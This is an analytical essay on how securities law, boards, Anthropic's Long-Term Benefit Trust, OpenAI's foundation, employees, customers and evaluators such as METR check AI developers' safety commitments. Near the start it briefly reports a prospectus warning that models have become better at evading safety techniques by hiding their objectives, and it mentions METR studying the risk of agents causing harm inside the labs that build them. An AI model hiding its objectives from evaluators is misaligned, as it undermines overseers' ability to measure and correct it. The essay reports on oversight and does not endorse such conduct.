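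This liability gives a company a strong reason to describe dangers fully. In its IPO filing, Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risk factors (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). That section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic told investors that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also said that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

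The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must "balance" shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. An investor who has read this can't complain that Anthropic promised to maximise profit. Despite its long warnings, the filing doesn't promise to put safety first either, because it leaves the company to decide how much weight to give each of the three.

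In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it would not slow down on its own. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced the delay to its next model. So the prospectus was a poor guide to what the company would do, at least in the short term. The company's lawyers had good reason not to tell investors that it would give up revenue for safety, since that would have created an expectation it might not meet.

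The amendments to Anthropic's prospectus show how securities law can lead companies to disclose information. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Eight days later it told investors that it had met that definition. It filed a further amendment, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 17 November, two days before trading began.

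A company may be misleading investors if it warns that an event could happen when it already has. Alphabet, Google's parent company, found a flaw in its Google+ social network that had exposed users' data, but told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over this, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to change "may imminently" once it believed it had met the threshold. METR's reports, published between the two amendments, may have had as much influence as this legal risk, and the available evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

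The law required Anthropic to tell people who were about to buy its shares that it had met the threshold, but did not require the company to do anything else about it.

### How a warning protects the company

Suppose a developer writes in its prospectus: "We may revise our safety policy at any time, and may remove commitments that limit the release of our products." A year later it openly removes one. That sentence makes it harder for an investor to argue that the company misled people about how permanent the commitment was. A court would ask what a reasonable investor would have understood from the whole document, and such an investor would have known that the commitment could be removed. Anthropic's description of its RSP as voluntary and open to amendment gives any reader much the same warning.

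Congress gave companies a further defence for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings. For those offerings, courts apply an older rule that they developed themselves, under which specific warnings can protect a company from liability for an optimistic forecast. A vague warning that "policies may change" gives less protection than one that names the policy and describes what might happen. Neither warning protects a company that has already secretly abandoned the policy.

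The warning that best protects a company from lawsuits also gives readers the least reason to trust its promises. If every developer included this warning, investors would learn little from it about which developers were likely to keep their promises.

Anthropic told investors that regulators had used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny, and could do so again, while "less transparent competitors" escaped it (Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). In investor filings, a company must include what the rules require and anything needed to keep its statements from misleading. It need not publish everything it knows about its models, so Lansing overstates the duty in describing companies as legally bound to tell the whole truth.

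### Promises that a company withdraws openly

Deception laws make it riskier for a developer to revise its policy without announcing the change. If it deletes a safeguard but its sales staff keep telling hospitals about it, each of those statements may be deceptive. The simplest way to avoid liability is to announce the change and correct the sales material, so these laws have much the same effect as the duty to disclose in the earlier cost model.

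Once a company publicly withdraws a promise, later conduct that departs from it no longer contradicts what the company says. Someone could still argue that the company never meant to keep the promise, that it had promised to give notice or get consent before any change, or that it applied the change to something customers had already given it. These arguments would rarely help against an open revision like Anthropic's in February 2026, which applied only to future decisions.

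Investors can recover only what they have lost. If a developer drops an expensive safeguard and its profits rise, its shareholders have no loss to claim for, even if everyone else is less safe. Shareholders who do win receive money, and the court would not normally order the company to restore the safeguard.

State attorneys general can ask for remedies besides money, so their cases are more likely to lead to a lasting rule. But they first have to find a deception or some other violation. There may be none if a developer never claimed to have a safeguard, or if it openly announced the safeguard's removal before selling anything without it.

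## Boards, trusts and foundations with power over the company

Unlike the regulators and courts described so far, a board of directors can reject an honest, lawful and profitable change because it thinks the change is a bad idea. At most companies this offers the public little protection, because shareholders elect the directors and stand to gain from the change. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people who are supposed to put a mission first have the power to choose most or all of the directors.

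### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors therefore have a duty, which Anthropic described to its investors, to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated purpose.

The statute doesn't say how much weight directors must give each interest. Directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflicting interest, and do not decide something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. If a board dropped a pause commitment after reading a long memo on why pausing alone would achieve nothing, a judge would have to let the decision stand even if the judge found the memo unconvincing. The same would be true if the board had kept the promise and given up a year's growth. The legal form therefore makes it safer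 for directors to sacrifice profit but hardly ever requires them to.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. SoftwareSeni's *Can AI Governance Survive the Public Markets* gives the required holding as 2% of the shares or $2 million in stock. The $2 million threshold applies only to listed companies, where the smaller of the two amounts is enough, so Anthropic's listing greatly reduced the holding required. Judging by the company's share count, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $28 billion at the offer price of $83. At that price, $2 million in stock is about 24,000 shares, which a group of shareholders can hold between them.

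A campaign group could raise that much money, but it would have to sue on the company's behalf and overcome the lenient standard courts apply to directors' decisions. Someone who owns no shares cannot sue, even though the stated benefit is for humanity. Delaware has had this type of company since 2013, but its courts have decided very few cases about the balancing duty, so nobody knows how badly a board would have to neglect the company's stated purpose before a judge stepped in.

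Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill this gap. The company wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted to give its directors the "accountability and incentives" to balance profit and purpose when the stakes were high.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has had five classes of common stock since its listing in November 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes most of their terms. The board decides whether to amend the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the last column shows each class's influence over the board.

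| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Influence over a change to the RSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Almost none |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None directly |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | Elects three of the seven directors |
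| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the trust's directors | Elects four of the seven directors |

Anthropic warned public investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Its largest business partners, Amazon and Google, have even less voting power. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts their stakes at 14.6% and 13.4%, all in shares without general votes. Their contracts with Anthropic for chips and financing may give them influence in other ways.

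The founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Amodei holds only about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The co-founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, and if they cannot agree, it is split the same way as the Class A shareholders' vote. The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven co-founders still at the company.

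The trust has four of the seven board seats to fill, but Zinner notes that one of them carries an additional approval requirement. If someone else can refuse the trust's choice for that seat, the trustees can be sure of choosing only three directors.

A director elected by the trust does not have to vote as the trustees wish. Directors owe their duties to the company, and according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees can advise a director and replace one who ignores their advice.

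The current trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty at the time of the listing. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. None of the four made their name in AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first among the expertise it wants in trustees. Trustees without that background can still refuse a bad change, but they are more likely to depend on Anthropic's staff to identify one.

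### Who can overrule the trust

Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can take the trustees to court. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", which serves an aim instead of particular people, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. Somebody else therefore has to be able to enforce it if the trustees neglect humanity's interests. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the trust's designers gave that right to Anthropic, the company the trustees oversee, and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

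The designers also included what they called a failsafe, which would let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who call this a "kill switch", argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that it protects investors from reckless trustees but also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

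For three years outsiders could not find out exactly how the failsafe worked. An earlier version of the company's charter, examined in the blog post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, set a voting threshold for modifying the trust. The blogger loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that by October 2026 the charter no longer let shareholders override the trustees. The charter allowed the trust's special share to be converted into an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of stock agreed. The blogger concluded that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was secret. On 22 October a Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), complained that investors were being asked to buy shares in a company whose most powerful overseer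 operated under undisclosed rules.

Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement as an exhibit to its prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Mowshowitz read the prospectus and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If so, changing the trust is presumably one of the limited matters on which Class E shares vote, and the founders' 50.1% is not enough to change it without other votes.

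If Mowshowitz is right, the listing changed what the trust can protect against. Anthropic designed the trust when the obvious danger was that investors would force the company to put profit first. That danger has receded because investors now have few votes. But the people who can help overrule the trust include the management it is supposed to check. All seven founders were working at Anthropic when it listed, and one of them is its chief executive.

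Requiring employees' votes is a safeguard if staff care more about the mission than their managers do. But those managers also decide staff pay and promotions. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, so anyone who leaves for a rival in protest also loses their vote.

### Whether the trust could have stopped version 3.0

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, its policy required the board to consult the trust but did not let the trust veto the change. The trustees could have stopped it only through the directors they had chosen, and those directors were not yet a majority of the board.

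On 14 April, seven weeks after version 3.0, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, quotes Anthropic as saying that the appointment gave the trust's directors a majority. Before then they had at most half the votes. An even split would probably not have blocked the rewrite in February, because the charter in force by the autumn let the chief executive break ties, and that rule may well have applied already.

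The trustees might also have been able to elect a fourth director before the board voted. Zinner dates the trust's right to elect four directors to February 2026, so this option depended on the right taking effect before the vote. The trustees would also have needed to know when the vote was coming, find a candidate who shared their objection, and keep their other three directors in agreement. This would have been difficult, and they had no guaranteed period in which to do it.

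No trustee is known to have publicly opposed the version 3.0 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, and neither Anthropic nor the trustees appear to have published any advice the trust gave on it. In late April, version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The trustees may have accepted the rewrite and asked for better oversight in return, but it is just as possible that they took little part in it and Anthropic proposed the new role itself.

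Trustees can learn from an outside review that a Risk Report is wrong, which makes their advice better informed, but they can still veto only Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals. Loops also found that Anthropic must warn the trust before certain major events, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Loops did not mention amendments to the safety policy among those events.

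The trust's majority on the board lasted only until May, when one of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned and left it with three of the six directors in office. In July, when the board approved the version of the policy that made the AI research threshold harder to reach, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others even if all of them had objected. Nothing suggests that the vote was close. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling a seat, without asking shareholders to amend anything, but by early October they had not replaced Kreps.

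### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had a much stronger power in 2023, when a charity controlled the whole company. The charity's directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

They had the legal right to do so. But almost the entire staff, more than 700 people, threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. The directors gave the public and the staff hardly any explanation. Within five days they agreed to Altman's return, and soon only one of the directors who had voted to remove him was still on the board.

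Fried and Reiter call this a case of "double trouble", in which people appointed to guard a mission harm both the investors and the mission. The directors came close to destroying the company, and many of its most safety-minded researchers later left, some to start potential competitors. Fried and Reiter consider the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's the only earlier example. When Unilever bought it in 2000, an independent board received the power to protect its social mission. In 2021 that board announced an end to sales through the company's Israeli licensee. After lawsuits and boycotts that cost it billions of dollars in market value, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely.

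Two cases are not much evidence, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge. The independent board at Ben & Jerry's had worked quietly for about twenty years before the dispute. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. It is unclear how far OpenAI's board was defending safety when it fired Altman. Fried and Reiter think that concern for the mission was at least part of the reason. A law firm hired by the next board concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Former directors testified in court in 2026 that Altman had misled them, as Fortune (2026) reported.

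Whatever their motive, the directors found they could dismiss Altman as chief executive but could not make anyone work for his replacement. They had not prepared what they needed to keep him out: a credible successor, enough money for the company to survive without new investors, and an explanation that would persuade much of the staff.

A veto over changes to a safety framework would be easier to use than the power to dismiss people. If directors refuse to approve a new version, the chief executive still has a job and employees can still sell their shares. The events of 2023 are thus a stronger warning about dismissals than about vetoes. That is a problem for Anthropic's trust, whose main power is to dismiss people. To stop a change over the founders' objections, trustees might have to replace directors in the middle of a dispute, with the whole company watching.

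### OpenAI's foundation and its undertakings

OpenAI spent much of the next two years trying to become a more conventional company. But a charity cannot simply hand its assets to investors, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states. In October 2025, after long negotiations, both agreed not to oppose a restructuring. Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

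The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, whose directors it appoints and can remove. In return for the officials' consent, OpenAI made commitments about how it would govern itself. The table lists those that matter most for published principles.

| OpenAI's undertaking | What an attorney general can do about it |
|---|---|
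| The company keeps the same mission as the foundation | Go to court if OpenAI changes or abandons it |
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | Go to court, though it is hard to prove what directors had in mind |
| The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | Go to court if OpenAI takes this power away |
| The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Defend the committee's power, but not make the committee use it |
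| OpenAI gives advance notice of significant changes to its governance | Object, negotiate or sue before the change happens, but apparently not veto it |

The first four undertakings are close to enforceable limits, because OpenAI's management can't delete them by editing a web page, and a public official can go to court over a breach. The last requires OpenAI to give notice of governance changes, which gives the officials time to act. If the other undertakings didn't rule out a change, OpenAI could presumably make it after giving notice, unless an official found another legal ground to stop it.

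None of the undertakings appears to require OpenAI to keep the current wording of the Preparedness Framework, the usage policies or the Model Spec, so OpenAI can rewrite them without asking either state. But the framework's wording matters less than it otherwise would, because the committee can halt a release even when the model is within the framework's risk thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power over an individual model.

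But the committee's independence is limited. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer. When the restructuring took effect, the foundation's other directors were also directors of the company. OpenAI promised that within a year at least one director besides Kolter would sit only on the foundation's board. Until most of the foundation's directors do, any decision to overrule the company will be made largely by people who also sit on the company's board.

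So far as the public knows, the committee has never ordered a halt. Management announced the slowdown of August 2026 as its own decision. The undertakings also seem untested in court, since Bonta's lawsuit that November relied on other laws.

Fried and Reiter think that OpenAI has kept most of its old risk, because its origins as a charity made it hard to weaken the foundation and investors still have no kill switch. That risk is a drawback for someone buying shares, but it is the most useful feature of the arrangement for someone who wants the company to keep a published principle despite a profitable offer. Its usefulness depends on the foundation's directors being willing to use their power and having learned from 2023 how to prepare to use it.

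### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, and he later added Microsoft as a defendant. He argued that they had taken his money for a charity that would develop AI safely and openly for the public, and had then turned it into a business that enriched its insiders. His central claim was breach of charitable trust, on the grounds that his donations had come with a binding purpose.

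Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was the most direct test so far of whether a developer's founding promises are legally binding. OpenAI replied that it had never promised Musk to remain a pure charity, that he had supported creating a for-profit company when he expected to control it, and that he had sued too late. It also pointed out that Musk had since founded a competitor, xAI.

In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring while the case was under way, because she thought it was a close question whether the founders' emails and conversations had created a trust. In January 2026 she ruled that there was enough evidence for a jury to consider. The trial took place that spring, and Fortune reported that the jury found against Musk on 18 May.

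The verdict shows how weak a donor's position is. Musk had a personal grievance, private emails from the founders and almost unlimited money for lawyers, and he still lost. Someone who had merely read OpenAI's Charter and believed it would have had much less to show a court. But the verdict does not mean that a charity can abandon its purpose whenever it likes. A jury could reject a donor's claim because the promise was too vague, the gift was not conditional on it, or the donor sued too late, and none of these would show that the promise had been kept.

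Jennings and Bonta achieved more without a trial. They had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed their cooperation to restructure. They could ask for written undertakings in return, without having to prove what the founders had said to one another in 2015. No attorney general has had the same leverage over Anthropic, because it has never been a charity.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta have no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Neither company is a public benefit corporation, and their founders control the shareholder vote. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths of those at Meta. Founders with that much power can keep or drop an expensive principle even if every other shareholder objects. When Google removed its list of banned AI applications in 2025, no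 outside body had the power to block the change.

Google has considered sharing that power. In March 2019 it appointed an external council to advise on AI ethics, then dissolved the council about a week later after employees objected to one member. The founders of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, spent years asking for a legal structure that would give their laboratory more independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without one.

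Meta has gone further, though not for AI development. Since 2020 its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts funded through a separate trust, has been able to overrule the company's decisions to remove or keep individual posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has promised to obey these rulings and generally does, but the board can only advise on the rules themselves. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech without first consulting the board, which later criticised the company for acting hastily. The new rules stayed in force, and the board then decided cases under them.

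## Employees, customers and outside evaluators

An AI developer needs skilled staff and paying customers, and it increasingly wants a credible outsider to vouch for it. Employees, customers and the outsiders who test its models cannot vote down a revision to its principles, as directors can, but any of these groups can make the change more damaging to the company by withdrawing.

### Employees who object

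Protests by thousands of Google employees helped end the company's part in Project Maven in 2018. In 2023, OpenAI employees brought Sam Altman back by threatening a mass walkout, but they were opposing the directors who were supposed to protect the mission. Employees who threaten to leave together can defend whatever they value, whether that is a published principle or the person they work for.

Resignations by a few people have achieved much less. In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Next Web reports that OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader resigned, and that the company disbanded its Mission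 Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months.

An employee who resigns over a principle can no longer argue for it inside the company. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in 1970 that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organisation in decline tends to lose its best critics. Former employees can still warn the public if their contracts allow it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after journalists exposed it.

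Staying to object is risky too. In one week of February 2026, an OpenAI researcher quit over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica. According to the radio station KFGO, OpenAI said it had fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false". Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right in a case like this.

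### Reporting a violation

Since October 2024, Anthropic has promised staff an anonymous way to report suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to a director if they concern the officer's conduct. Anthropic also promised to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop anyone raising safety concerns in public.

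An internal channel for reporting violations is useful to an employee who finds out that a colleague skipped a test. But the officer who receives the report also proposes amendments to the policy, and so can respond to a well-founded complaint either by enforcing the rule or by proposing to change it, as Anthropic did with its testing interval in 2024.

SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, adds legal protection for the fairly small group of employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This would clearly include someone who tests whether models can help make biological weapons, but probably not a salesperson who hears colleagues promise a customer a model without its usual safeguards. Contractors are not covered because they are not employees. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report what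 they reasonably believe is illegal conduct.

A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

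The protection against retaliation is fairly strong. An employee who sues over a dismissal has to show that their report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

Suppose a board deletes a requirement for outside testing, follows its own procedure and publishes a justification on time. An employee who reports this has no violation to point to. SB 53 might still protect the employee's job if the employee has good reason to think that the next release, without that testing, would pose a specific and substantial danger, but it would not restore the requirement.

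### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a summary of the dispute by the news site Bot Mutiny.

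Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

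OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, notes that the company was not more specific. OpenAI also said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

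Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee doing an assigned job with good motives can still send an evaluator a document that company rules protect. A company can also enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose work has become inconvenient. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the rules, the messages, and how OpenAI had treated similar lapses by other staff.

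SB 53 probably does little to help the three. Even if they were all covered employees, the law protects disclosures only to certain recipients, and METR is not one of them. An employee who takes a concern to the Attorney General therefore has stronger legal protection than one who explains it to the evaluator investigating the incident.

The researchers addressed their letter to bodies that included OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. None of these bodies is known to have reversed the dismissals. The researchers warned in the letter that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had before. That fear could spread even if OpenAI was right, because other employees cannot see the evidence either, and their safest course is to tell evaluators less.

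### When a usage rule becomes part of a contract

Customers, unlike employees, can negotiate promises that a court will enforce. Suppose a hospital's contract with a developer requires the developer to keep a certain medical safety filter until the end of 2027. If the developer removes the filter before then, the hospital can ask a court for compensation, and perhaps for an order to restore the filter. The developer needs the hospital's agreement to change the contract, although it can rewrite its public policy at any time.

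Only the hospital and the developer would normally have that protection. Patients usually could not sue under the contract, and the hospital could give up the filter in return for a discount. Most customers have much less bargaining power than the hospital and accept standard terms, which let the developer change its rules after giving notice.

A usage policy binds the customer rather than the developer, which can choose not to enforce it. If a contract prohibits a police force from using a model for mass surveillance, the people under surveillance generally have no right to enforce that term. They depend on the developer to insist on it, even when the customer is powerful and wants it removed.

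### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic faced such a demand in February 2026 from the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. These customers could not use Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion.

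In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept that language. Anthropic refused on the 26th. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

The department could have bought from another company, since it already had contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI. But on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The exclusion also affected military contractors that used Claude in the department's systems, so Anthropic stood to lose other customers too.

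A serious argument supports the Pentagon's position. An elected government is responsible for its armed forces and has reason to worry if a private supplier can decide which lawful operations they may carry out. That worry justifies choosing a different supplier, but it is a weaker reason to treat the company that refused as a security risk.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal district court in California largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its First Amendment rights, as Nolan reports. On 25 September, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit sided with the government under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judges Katsas and Rao found that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion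 about the security risk. Judge Henderson dissented.

The two courts reviewed slightly different decisions, so both rulings could stand. But the appeals court's reasoning poses a difficulty for any developer that wants to keep control over how customers use its models. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A company needs some ability of this kind if it wants to do more than write its limits into a contract.

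On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises the petition, in which Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says the department skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, took a similar view of the stakes in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Its members sell to the government, so they have an interest in a narrow definition of supply chain risk.

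In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided the petition by early December, and the September ruling still stood.

Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence so far that a developer will sometimes accept commercial risk to keep a limit it could have dropped. No trustee, regulator or court had required the company to refuse. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections.

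In the same week, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its promise to pause. It may have kept the two prohibitions but not that promise partly because a pause demanded more. A company that refuses one customer can keep building models and selling them to everyone else, but it could lose its place among the leading developers if it pauses for long. The prohibitions were also specific, so Anthropic could hardly have accepted Hegseth's terms and told its staff that nothing had changed.

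But Anthropic could withhold only its own models. The Pentagon could still seek the same uses from a rival, and the government's response gave rivals a reason to hesitate before writing similar limits.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators need a company's permission to see most of the relevant information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". The company had promised stronger outside assessment a month earlier. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead study that information and publish evidence and conclusions.

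Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly on the level of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Sizov (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»*, a Ukrainian report on the arrangement, sets out the terms for publication:

- METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them.
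- Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. Examples are customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models.
- METR can tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the material itself.

These are good terms for an evaluator. The last one matters most, because a company that abuses its right to redact has to expect METR to say so publicly.

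In METR's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, described earlier, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, according to METR. That is much broader than a right to redact a few fixed categories. The study had begun on 12 August, two months before the announcement, so Anthropic and METR may have agreed on its terms before then. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the study for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

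METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models, which it discloses on its website. It depends more on the companies' permission to examine their work. No law requires Anthropic to host METR in its offices, so presumably either side can end the arrangement. An evaluator that expects to need access again next year has some reason to be tactful, although METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's August Risk Report.

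A company can also choose which evaluators to admit. Five weeks before it announced METR's access, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Besides METR, Anthropic is working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

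### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow

OpenAI has given METR substantial access for particular projects. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, and in late August 2026 it published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also promised to let outside safety monitors work inside the company, and the three dismissed researchers urged it to keep that promise.

The best-documented case of outside access at Google DeepMind is a pilot exercise in early 2026, in which METR studied the risk that AI agents might cause harm inside the companies that build them. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of reasoning. Companies could withdraw without a public announcement, so the public might not have learned of a refusal.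 Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced a standing arrangement like Anthropic's.

| METR's work | What it could examine | Who controlled what it published |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | The model, samples of its reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a safety checklist | OpenAI reviewed the text, and METR removed some details |
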